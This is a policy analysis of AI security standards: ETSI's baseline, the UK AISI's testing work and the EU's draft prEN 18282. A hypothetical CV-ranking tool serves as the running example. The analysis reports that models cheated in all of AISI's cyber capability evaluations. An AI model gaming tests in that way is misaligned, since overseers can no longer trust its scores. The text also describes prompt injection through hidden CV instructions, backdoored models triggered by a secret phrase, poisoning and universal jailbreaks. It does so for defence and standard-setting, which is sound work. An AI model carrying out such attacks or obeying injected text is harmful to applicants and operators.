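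The examples are often much more precise than the provisions. In one, a chatbot developer patches critical vulnerabilities within 48 hours, moderate ones within 14 days and minor ones within 30. In another, a 20% rise in fraud signals starts an investigation. A firm can start from these figures, although ETSI does not explain why it chose them and in a few places leaves the number as "X". ETSI also marks some measures, such as adopting a formal risk management framework, as unsuitable for small organisations. A small team can record its risk assessments on a wiki page instead. For evaluating models, the guide points to Inspect, a free testing tool from AISI.

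ETSI deliberately left the method for verifying conformity out of the guide and planned a separate document for it, TS 104 216. The European Standard already refers to that document as guidance on evaluating AI systems against the provisions. In January 2026, techUK reported that TS 104 216 was still in development, and no published version seems to have appeared by early December. Until one does, a firm can declare that it conforms, but an auditor who wants to check has to invent the tests, so two auditors could reach different verdicts on the same CV tool.

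Another ETSI committee, which works on testing methods, has published a more general approach to conformity assessment, TS 104 008, which was announced in January (ETSI, 2026). Organisations using it turn broad requirements into measurements that software can take continuously, instead of relying on occasional audits. ETSI designed the method mainly to help providers monitor their systems under the EU AI Act, and it covers quality and transparency as well as security.

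This would suit products whose models keep changing. The Leeds firm could use software to run its doctored CVs every night and raise an alarm when too many succeed. But somebody would still have to set the threshold, and the baseline standard contains no guidance on that.

TS 104 033, which ETSI (2026) announced in June, covers the computers and software on which developers train and run models. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, it prohibits remote access to the most powerful administrator accounts and includes support for a secure start-up process that detects altered components. Customers who share AI chips should not be able to access each other's work. A platform should also protect models while processing them, detect attempts to extract sensitive information through a model's answers, and be able to resume training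 after an attack.

These requirements add some of the detail missing from "proportionate protections", especially for a developer that trains its model in somebody else's data centre. But they are not part of the baseline, so a developer can conform to EN 304 223 while using a platform that doesn't meet them. ETSI only recommends that contracts with cloud companies support compliance with its infrastructure provisions. A further report, TR 104 159, will cover the risks of generative AI, according to Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems*.

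### Adoption so far

National standards bodies adopted the standard quickly. Estonia's version took effect on 31 December 2025, and Slovenia published its own on 6 January 2026. Adoption is weak evidence that companies use the standard, because national bodies have to adopt every European Standard. The Estonian catalogue entry for ETSI's standard lists no related EU directive or regulation, so following the standard does not bring a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

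There seem to be no public figures on how many companies follow the standard. Hall expected organisations to cite it in internal policies, supplier requirements and procurement, and to use it when preparing evidence for audits. DSIT worked to encourage adoption after publication, which suggests that many companies had not yet adopted it. The missing conformance document probably slows adoption, since suppliers gain less from meeting a standard when they cannot easily prove that they meet it.

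Buyers do not have to wait for that document. An employer that wants the Leeds firm's tool can name EN 304 223 in the contract and make selected recommendations binding. For example, it can require an independent tester to attack the tool every year and someone to review the tool's logs. The employer and the firm can also agree a limit on how many doctored CVs may succeed.

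## 2023 to 2026: what the UK AI Safety Institute contributes

AISI has contributed to common security requirements mainly by publishing ways to test AI systems and reporting what it found. For example, ETSI's guide to its baseline points to a free AISI tool for evaluating models. AISI has not written a baseline or set a pass mark itself. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and hoped that practices worked out with companies could later inform formal standards.

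### What "security" means in AISI's name

The government founded AISI in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, where developers agreed to submit new models for testing. By February 2024 the institute had started testing models before their release, and by May it had more than 30 technical researchers, according to AISI's list of its work. AISI explained in October 2024 that it had spent its first year concentrating on models likely to match or beat the best general-purpose systems. It was therefore unlikely to test a product like the Leeds firm's CV-ranking tool.

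Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the institute in February 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said its scientists would study whether AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and how it could undermine human control, but would not decide what counts as bias or look into freedom of speech. In a written statement to Parliament later that month, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, the government added fraud and child sexual abuse to these risks and said that DSIT handled bias and AI assurance (checking whether AI systems can be trusted) elsewhere.

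The new name is a little misleading for anyone interested in baselines. In ETSI's standard, security means protecting an AI system from attackers, whereas AISI mostly works on protecting the country from people who misuse AI or from AI that escapes control. The two overlap at a model's safeguards, which is where AISI's work is most useful for a baseline. For example, someone who jailbreaks a model to get advice on weapons is both attacking the model and misusing it.

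### Methods for testing safeguards

Shortly before the renaming, AISI published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse. In May 2025 it followed them with an example *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting.

In a safety case, a developer claiming that its model will not help a novice grow a dangerous virus would break that claim into smaller ones that a reviewer can check. It might argue that the model refuses such requests, that experts needed many hours to get around the refusals, and that staff would notice a new jailbreak quickly enough to block it. The reviewer can then identify which part has the weakest evidence. This is much more specific than the "appropriate and effective security evaluation" in the 2023 guidelines, although someone still has to decide how many hours are enough.

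In September 2025, AISI and NCSC explored how far the software industry's bug-reporting methods could work for jailbreaks. ETSI's baseline already requires developers and operators to publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and this work could help firms decide what to cover in theirs. Jailbreaks are often harder to handle than ordinary bugs because there may be no clean fix and the same trick may work on a competitor's model.

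AISI also looks for such weaknesses itself. *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from the same month, describes voluntary work that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), did with Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies gave the testers access to internal tools and details of their safeguards that outsiders do not normally see. The testers found weaknesses in the safeguards, and the companies fixed them.

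This arrangement probably improves security faster than any standard could, because the people who find a weakness talk directly to the people who can fix it. But it does so only at the companies that take part, while other developers get the general lessons that Anthropic and OpenAI chose to publish. AISI has set no requirement that a buyer could ask another company to meet. AISI has since signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind and started a collaboration with Microsoft that includes testing safeguards.

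Secure infrastructure is much closer to the subject of ETSI's baseline, but AISI has produced less on it. Its list of work includes neither the January 2026 call for information on secure AI infrastructure nor any infrastructure requirements for developers.

### What the tests have found

AISI published its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, based on two years of testing. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the report as shared evidence for government, industry and researchers. It states that officials would use the findings to inform policy and guide their work with developers, but it does not turn them into rules.

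AISI's findings since then cast doubt on safeguards. In February 2026, it announced an automated method that produces *universal jailbreaks*, which work on many harmful requests, against the best-defended systems. In October it reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but its effect might not last if someone trained the model further. In a letter to the prime minister on 30 November, AISI's leaders wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". They saw "no reliable evidence" that they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

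A baseline that required a model to resist every jailbreak would therefore be impossible to meet at present. A more realistic baseline would require developers to measure how much effort a jailbreak takes and to have other controls for when one succeeds.

AISI's trend figures also affect the case for protecting model weights. In the summer of 2026, it found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the newer figure holds, even perfect protection of a frontier model's weights would keep its hacking abilities out of general circulation for only about half a year. That delay is still useful because it gives defenders time to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

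### How a shared test can become a requirement

AISI released Inspect, its testing tool, in the spring of 2024. A tester gives Inspect a set of tasks and connects it to a model, which can use tools or hold a long conversation while working on the tasks. Another model can then grade the answers. The Leeds firm could use Inspect to test a model with its doctored CVs. AISI later added dozens of ready-made tests. In June 2026 it opened up parts of the rest of its testing platform, so that other organisations could use them as a reference architecture for their own platforms.

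A tool like this can become a *de facto* requirement, which firms have to meet in practice although no law or standard contains it. First, several evaluators adopt the tool because it is free and saves them work. Their results become easier to compare, so developers start running the same tests before release to avoid surprises. Buyers and insurers then get used to seeing the results and ask for them in contracts, and a supplier without results has to explain why.

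Inspect has passed the first of these stages. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including in the US, and says it could become the industry standard. Britain is well placed to encourage this because in December 2025 it became coordinator of a network of AI institutes from nine countries and the EU that works on common ways of evaluating advanced AI, according to DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. There is much less evidence that buyers ask for Inspect results.

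Even if they did, a shared tool would not give them a shared level of security. Two firms can use the same tool with different settings. In 2026 AISI found that agents' measured capabilities changed when it raised the usual limits on how much computation they could use. Simple arithmetic shows how much a limit can matter. If each attempt at an attack has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

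10 attempts: 1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%

100 attempts: 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

Both testers could truthfully report that they had run the same attack with Inspect. A requirement would have to specify the number of attempts as well as the tool.

The model can also distort the result. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a score means little unless someone has checked how the model got it.

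Good tests also go out of date quickly. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that was its hardest cyberattack test. OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used it, and GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (2026). ETSI needed eight months to turn its finished specification into a European Standard. A standard that named a particular test would probably be out of date by the time it was published, which is a good reason to leave tests to a body that can replace them without a vote.

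AISI's freedom to change its tools at any time suits research, but it would be unfair to a firm whose contracts depended on the results. With a European Standard, national bodies have to approve any change, and companies can object beforehand. Developers can also tune their models to a published test. techUK (2024) noted that in early 2024 AISI was keeping its detailed results and methods private to prevent manipulation. However, a secret test cannot serve as a common requirement, and AISI has published far more since then.

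Finally, testing a model reveals little about the organisation that runs it. For example, prompting a model cannot show whether its developer knows where all the copies of its weights are.

### Access that depends on goodwill

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In May 2024, during AISI's first year, a committee of MPs found that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release, according to Rowe in *MPs on AI*. The committee wanted the next government to name developers that refused.

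In September 2026 the US government became an obstacle to AISI's access to new models. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI, and said that no organisation outside the US had access. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure first, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model because "they're American companies". Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models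 from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

AISI still had some access to new models. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. It could presumably also test publicly released models, as any customer could, but too late to influence their launch. Access to Mythos 5.1 was harder to get because only approved partners could use it.

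AISI regained access after 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so it is unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. Asked whether the access would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

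The interruption lasted only seventeen days, but it came during a month of major releases and showed that goodwill from the companies is not enough. A British law could require developers to submit a model before selling it in Britain. That would deal with a company that refused, but it could not make the White House agree. A developer caught between the two governments might launch later in Britain, and the British government would then have to choose between testing and prompt access for its own businesses.

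### The frontier AI bill that has not appeared

Labour had planned such a law. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes media reports of a bill that would make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, further from ministers' control. The bill would also have required companies to submit their models to AISI for testing, according to Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*, a Romanian news report from June 2025. By then the government had postponed the bill, partly to align with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment. Kyle planned to introduce a broader bill in the next session of Parliament that would also cover copyright.

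That bill had not appeared by September 2026, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported no progress on it under Andy Burnham. That month, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill to ban artificial superintelligence. His bill has no government backing and is unlikely to become law, and it would not set ordinary security requirements even if it passed.

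In October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, replied that his announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The following month, MPs argued for legislation in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They listed ten gaps in the UK's framework, including the lack of legal powers to get access to models, check companies' safety claims independently or stop a deployment. They also pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not settle what happens when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

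On 30 November Burnham promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services, data centres and managed IT providers. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he also wants G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027. He did not announce a frontier AI bill.

The government is relying on voluntary standards for now, and it has given AISI a larger part in them. Burnham's office said AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. In its letter, AISI promised drafts within weeks on monitoring frontier models, transparency about automated research and risk management, according to Inc. Russia (2026). None seems to have appeared by early December. The drafts would bring AISI closer to writing common requirements than any of its earlier work, though the listed subjects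 concern the control of frontier models more than the ordinary security in ETSI's baseline. President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, so American developers may face little domestic pressure to adopt the standards.

### Should AISI set requirements for testing firms?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a different kind of standard-setting for AISI, which would help define what an assurance firm must be able to do before the government trusts it to test AI for sensitive uses, especially in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service (UKAS), the national body that checks the competence of testers and certifiers, would certify firms that met the requirements. Public bodies could choose a tester from the list of certified firms, and the certificate would also help firms win private customers.

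DSIT counted 524 companies in the AI assurance market in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). They contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, and DSIT thought the figure could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption came down. Cavanaugh and Camilleri give nearly £20 billion by 2030, but the date seems to be a mistake. Reaching £18.8 billion by then would take growth of more than 60% a year, rather than about 30%. Independent firms are a relatively small part of this market, so a certificate could help buyers find them.

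The proposal would address a weakness in the ETSI baseline, which gives buyers no easy way to tell a competent tester from an incompetent one. But certified testers would still need ETSI's missing document on verifying conformity to know what to test.

There is also a good case against giving AISI this job. Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves warn against overstretching its technical staff, and accept that ministers would have to widen its remit deliberately. The government told Parliament in 2025 that AI assurance belonged elsewhere. AISI's budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), but people who can build a test like Zero Energy are scarce, and working on certification rules would take them away from testing models.

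A larger role could also damage the cooperation AISI depends on. Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily showed it details of their safeguards. They might be more careful if the same institute wrote requirements that their customers or regulators could later use against them. AISI could also have a conflict of interest, since it might favour testers who use Inspect over those with equally good tools of their own.

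Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that no other public body is better placed to do this. That is probably true for frontier models, but much less convincing for chatbots and recruitment tools, where NCSC and the standards bodies already have relevant experience. A sensible compromise would be for AISI to advise on the skills needed to test the most capable models, while UKAS runs the scheme and others write the criteria for ordinary systems. That would take a small team some time each year, and AISI would not have to judge individual firms.

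## 2026: the EU's draft security standard for high-risk AI

ETSI's baseline and cooperation with AISI are voluntary, but Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act will require providers to secure their high-risk systems. In May 2026, CEN and CENELEC sent out a draft European Standard on how to do this, prEN 18282, for public comment.

### What Article 15(5) demands

Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. The provider's technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

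The article does not specify how resistant a system has to be, so the Leeds firm with the CV-ranking tool could read it and still not know whether to test ten doctored CVs or a thousand. The firm could write its own argument that the tool complies, but a national authority might disagree. A harmonised standard would give the firm a safer option.

The Commission checks a finished standard against the law and its own request before citing it in the EU's Official Journal. Help Net Security's *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment* (2026) explains that a provider that follows the cited standard then has a presumption of conformity, which holds unless someone shows that the product does not meet the law.

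A standard has no such effect before citation, however good it is. The European Commission confirmed this in February 2026 in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. The Commission can later restrict or withdraw the citation if an EU government or the European Parliament formally objects.

### From circumstances to measures

CEN-CENELEC's draft expands the single paragraph of Article 15(5) into 55 pages. A provider starts with the system's circumstances, including its purpose, how people use it and which assets an attacker might want. It then identifies vulnerabilities (weaknesses in the system) and threats (ways someone could exploit them), and decides which of the resulting risks it needs to reduce and which it can accept. These decisions feed into the broader risk management that the AI Act requires.

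An important circumstance for the Leeds firm is that strangers write the files its tool reads. The vulnerability is that a language model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from ordinary text, and the threat is an applicant who hides an instruction in a CV. The main risk is that a weak candidate takes a better one's place on the shortlist.

The draft has two definitions of risk. One comes from the AI Act and combines the probability of harm with its severity. The other, for cybersecurity risk, covers loss or disruption from an incident, and a note connects it with harm to "an organization". In a case like this, the firm loses little if one applicant cheats, but the person she displaces may lose a job. A provider that relied on the second definition could therefore rate the risk as minor.

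The Commission refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, for the AI Act's rules on quality management, partly because its concept of risk differs from the Act's. CEN-CENELEC mention harm to health, safety and fundamental rights in the introduction to their draft standard, and they should also add it to the definition of cybersecurity risk.

Once the provider knows its risks, it chooses measures. The table applies each of the five verbs in Article 15(5) to a different problem with the CV tool. The examples do not come from the draft.

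| Problem | How it could affect the CV tool | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone submits hundreds of fake CVs praising an invented college, and the firm later trains the tool on them | Prevent: train only on CVs from verified applicants |
| Model poisoning | A model that the firm downloads gives top marks to any CV with a secret phrase | Detect: look for small changes in wording that cause large changes in score |
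| Evasion | An applicant hides an instruction in white text | Respond: hold the application until a person has read it |
| Confidentiality attack | Someone queries the tool repeatedly to learn whether a certain person's CV was in its training data | Control: limit how many queries one account can make |
| Model flaw | The tool puts its own instructions and the applicant's text into one block, so the model confuses them | Resolve: redesign the tool to keep them apart |

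The draft has 25 headings, one for each of the five verbs applied to each of the five problems. This should discourage providers from relying on a single filter with no plan for when it fails. CEN-CENELEC define "control" as limiting the consequences of an attack over time so that the system can keep running at an acceptable level of risk. This is especially useful for AI because a firm often can't remove a weakness in a language model but can limit the damage.

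The structure works less well for language models. CEN-CENELEC define both direct and indirect prompt injection, which ETSI's baseline does not. But they give threats to generative AI only about one page, without separate headings for the five verbs, compared with more than two pages for data poisoning. The chapter's order follows a law whose list of attacks comes mostly from research on image classifiers and similar models. Many providers, like the Leeds firm, now build on rented language models and will probably need the page on generative AI more than the rest of the chapter.

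### Testing and alternative measures

The provider must then test its system. The draft covers tests of resistance to poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality attacks and exploitation of the model, as well as red-team tests that combine several methods. It also covers when to repeat tests and how much testers should assume an attacker knows. That assumption can change the result, because an applicant who has seen the Leeds firm's filter can write an instruction that gets past it, while one who has to guess may never succeed.

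CEN-CENELEC say that the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. But the part on acceptance criteria for tests is less than a page long, so it can hardly set thresholds for every high-risk use, from exam marking to border control. Providers will probably have to set their own thresholds and justify them. The draft still improves on the ETSI baseline, which has no acceptance criteria.

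Finally, the provider documents its circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and tests, and writes instructions for use. The Leeds firm's customers need those instructions to know which attacks the tool might miss.

The draft covers only AI-specific security, so a provider could do all this and still lose its customers' data to someone with a stolen password. Article 15(5) is broader, since an ordinary software bug that lets an attacker alter a system's output is also a vulnerability. Even with a presumption of conformity, the provider would therefore have to prove in some other way that it had met part of its duty. An annex to the draft sets out which of the Act's requirements the draft aims to cover, and providers can use it to check what else they need to do.

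CEN-CENELEC also accept that some defences are immature or unavailable for some kinds of system. If a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This is fair to a firm that rents a model, because such a firm cannot inspect the model's training data for poisoning and has to rely on tests of the finished tool.

Providers may wrongly treat "not reasonably attainable" as "expensive". The AI Act lets the provider of a recruitment tool carry out its own conformity assessment, so perhaps nobody outside the firm will read the justification before the tool goes on sale. The exception also fits badly with the European Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, under which a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible. The Commission could reasonably ask for conditions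 that an alternative must meet, such as evidence that it stops the same attacks about as often.

### Comparison with the ETSI baseline

| | ETSI's EN 304 223 | CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI based on deep neural networks, whatever its use | High-risk systems under the AI Act, whatever the technique; other providers can also use it |
| Kind of security | AI-specific and some conventional security, from design to disposal | AI-specific only |
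| Intended users | Developers, system operators and data custodians | Mainly providers |
| Whom it binds | Nobody, unless a contract or law requires it | Nobody, but providers of high-risk systems will have to meet Article 15(5) in some way |
| Depth | 72 mostly short provisions, with examples in a separate guide | 55 pages, including 25 headings on measures and a chapter on testing |
| Status in early December 2026 | Published | Draft |
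| Legal effect under the AI Act | None | None yet; presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers if the Commission cites it |

The two standards differ in scope. The ETSI standard covers systems that rely on deep neural networks, as Help Net Security reported in January. A bank that scores loan applicants with decision trees, an older and simpler technique, may therefore have a high-risk system that is outside ETSI's scope but inside CEN-CENELEC's. The shop's chatbot is in scope for ETSI but not for CEN-CENELEC, because it is not high-risk.

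The two texts also use the word "operator" differently. In ETSI's text, a system operator deploys or maintains a system. In CEN-CENELEC's draft, which follows the AI Act, an operator can be almost any business in the supply chain, including the provider, an importer or a distributor. A contract that gives duties to "the operator" should specify which definition it uses.

Following the ETSI text brings no presumption of conformity with the AI Act because the Commission never asked ETSI to write a standard for the Act. The Commission addressed both its original standardisation request and the 2025 replacement, which covers high-risk AI, to CEN and CENELEC alone. ETSI can do such work, as it has drafted 17 standards for the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on connected products and software. Help Net Security describes these standards as candidates for harmonised status.

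The ETSI baseline would probably have failed the Commission's review even if the Commission had asked for it. The checklist calls for requirements on a product's design and properties rather than on a company's competence or resources, and many of ETSI's provisions concern training staff, writing policies and managing suppliers. CEN-CENELEC have put their comparable material on organisational controls in an annex of recommendations, which suits the checklist better. But a buyer may care just as much about the competence of the supplier's staff.

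The Leeds firm could still use the threat model, test reports and logs it produced for the ETSI standard as evidence under Article 15(5). It would have to explain why they are sufficient, because it would not have a presumption of conformity.

### Why the standards were late

The Commission first asked for AI standards in May 2023, before the AI Act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025. The Act was published in July 2024, which left the experts about nine months to work with the final text. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service.

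In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found basic problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each should cover. In a presentation to the Council of the European Union that year, the committee asked national bodies to send better comments that reflected a national consensus, and to support newly appointed experts. Inexperience and a large volume of poor comments had probably slowed the work. The security standard reached public comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months behind the date in its catalogue entry.

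In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already working on the standards would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then show them to the working groups for final comments. The boards also allowed a standard to skip its final vote.

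Normally, national bodies vote on a draft at the *enquiry* stage and send comments. The committee revises the text, and the national bodies hold a formal vote on the revised version. Under the emergency measures, a positive vote at the enquiry stage is enough for publication. CEN-CENELEC would address the enquiry comments in the next version, which the committee would start preparing immediately after publication.

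Experts who object that this weakens consensus have a good case. A national body might vote yes at the enquiry stage because it expects the committee to correct a mistake, but the standard might then be published with the mistake still in it. If the Commission then cites the standard, the mistake gains legal effect, and companies may build products around it before a corrected version appears. The small drafting group could make this worse, because fewer people see the text while it is still easy to change.

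CEN-CENELEC replied that the working groups would still see every draft and that the enquiry would be open to everyone. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) explains that anyone in a member country can comment, even without belonging to its national body. But consultation is less valuable if comments cannot change the version that companies will use first.

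A single vote is not unusual. ETSI's baseline went through a combined consultation and vote in three months, and mistakes remained in the text. They do little harm because the standard is voluntary and has no legal effect under the AI Act. Skipping a vote is harder to defend for a text that will be used to help determine whether a product complies with the law.

Outsiders also find it hard to judge how much consensus there is. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work and that the committee did not publish its members' affiliations or its minutes. The Commission replied that a survey of the committee had found that more than half of the experts came from civil society, public authorities and academia or were independent. An independent consultant, however, may also have large companies as clients.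 The Commission also admitted that it had no official figures and that officials could see only which national body had appointed an expert, even on the committee's own platform.

In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press for more openness. That seems right. The Commission can review a finished standard without knowing who wrote each clause, but a small firm or charity needs to see the arguments while it can still influence them.

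### New deadlines and the first finished standard

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products. By the summer of 2026, providers still had no harmonised standard to follow. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment dated 8 July, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the first deadline. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the delay was meant to allow time for standards and other support.

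The delay was reasonable for firms that would otherwise have had to guess what regulators wanted. But it also means that providers of recruitment and credit-scoring tools don't have to meet Article 15(5) for another 16 months. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 gain better security but little else. The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready.

In the meantime, CEN-CENELEC finished EN 18286, the first AI Act standard. It covers the quality management system that a provider must have, such as its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring AI. The standard went through a final vote, which CEN-CENELEC closed on 11 June 2026. It was published by the end of July, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system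 for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says that EN 18286 also addresses cybersecurity. However, the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) describes a presumption of conformity only with Article 17, which covers quality management. This gives limited assurance about security, because a firm with excellent procedures for approving a security test can still run a poor test.

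### The vote on prEN 18282

No result of the enquiry vote on prEN 18282 seems to have been public by early December 2026. National standards bodies had collected comments on the CEN-CENELEC draft over the summer. Germany's DIN, for example, accepted them until 15 July. On 21 October, the European Parliament's research service still listed every AI Act standard except EN 18286 as under development. The catalogue entry for prEN 18282 gives a planned publication date of 12 January 2027.

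It is also unclear whether the standard will skip its final vote, since CEN-CENELEC's announcement does not name the six drafts chosen for special treatment. EN 18286 gives a rough idea of how long citation takes after publication. The Commission cited it about 11 weeks after 30 July, when CEN-CENELEC described it as published. If the security standard is published on 12 January and citation takes equally long, the Commission will cite it around the end of March, and providers will have about eight months to apply it before 2 December 2027.

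That leaves some room for a final vote. If revising the text and voting again took four months, citation would slip to about the end of July, and providers would have four months left. Small firms would find this tight, though they could prepare from the near-final text. CEN-CENELEC adopted the shortcut when the duties were due to start in August 2026, and the later deadline makes the shortcut harder to justify. Correcting the text now would also make less work for providers than issuing a second version soon after they had adapted to the first.

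If the standard is late or inadequate, Article 41 of the AI Act allows the Commission to write *common specifications*, which would also bring a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write them, but said it would reconsider if a finished standard failed its review. It also said it might issue guidance to fill gaps. Guidance would be quicker, but a provider that followed it would not get the presumption.

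The Leeds firm can already use the draft to plan its tests, but it should not advertise that it conforms, because the text may change. Cost could be a minor obstacle, since DIN sells copies of the draft from €149.80, while ETSI's standards are free. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law, so the final version should be easier to obtain once the Commission has cited it.

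The firm also depends on its model's supplier, which has even less guidance to follow. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It recommends that suppliers follow its code of practice instead, but doing so does not give them a presumption of conformity.

### The UK's position

Although Britain has left the EU, the British Standards Institution (BSI) is still a member of CEN and CENELEC, so it can send experts, comment and vote. BSI put the draft out for comment on the day the European enquiry opened, according to its *BS EN 18282 Artificial intelligence — Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026).

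CEN-CENELEC members must adopt a finished European Standard unchanged as a national standard, so Britain would get a "BS EN 18282" written to support an EU law that British ministers and MPs had no vote on. The standard would be voluntary in Britain and would bring no legal benefit under British law. But it would be worth following for a British firm with EU customers, because the presumption of conformity does not depend on where the provider is based.

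Britain has no say in the decisions that give the standard its legal force. The Commission decides what to request and whether to cite the finished standard, and only EU governments and the European Parliament can formally object. If the Commission wanted stricter rules on alternative measures, for instance, BSI could argue about the wording in committee, but the Commission could still refuse to cite the text.

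EU law also limits who can make decisions inside the standards bodies. ETSI's members include many companies from outside Europe, which can normally vote. But under a regulation of December 2022, only national standardisation bodies can decide whether to accept a Commission request and whether to adopt the resulting standard. These must be bodies that EU countries have notified to the Commission, with a similar arrangement for the other countries of the European Economic Area, so BSI no longer qualifies.

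This did not affect the AI baseline, because the Commission had not requested it, so BSI could vote on a text that originated in the UK government. The Commission did request ETSI's Cyber Resilience Act standards, so British experts can help draft them but BSI has no part in the final decision. The same rule covers CEN and CENELEC, so BSI's vote on prEN 18282 may carry less weight than its vote on a standard the Commission did not request.

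By working through ETSI, the UK therefore gained a good deal of influence over a standard with little legal force. Its influence over what high-risk providers must do in the EU depends mainly on the technical arguments that BSI's experts make in committee. Those experts could usefully press for fuller treatment of prompt injection, which ETSI's guide already covers with examples for several kinds of firm.

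## 2025 and 2026: requirements in the United States, China and ISO

A British firm that follows ETSI's baseline and prepares for the EU's draft standard faces separate requirements if it sells in the United States or China. ISO and IEC also publish standards for use in any country.

### Low, moderate and high impact

The US government rates its computer systems by how much harm a security failure would do. Under NIST's standard FIPS 199, agencies separately rate the impact of a loss of confidentiality, of integrity (someone has altered the information) and of availability. The impact is low if the loss would have a "limited" adverse effect on the organisation or on individuals, moderate if the effect would be "serious", and high if it would be "severe or catastrophic". The highest of the three ratings becomes the system's level.

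Suppose a federal agency bought the hypothetical CV-ranking tool from Leeds. A leak of applicants' details would be serious, and so would a manipulated ranking. A breakdown would matter less, because recruiters could read the CVs themselves. The overall level is therefore:

max(moderate, moderate, low) = moderate

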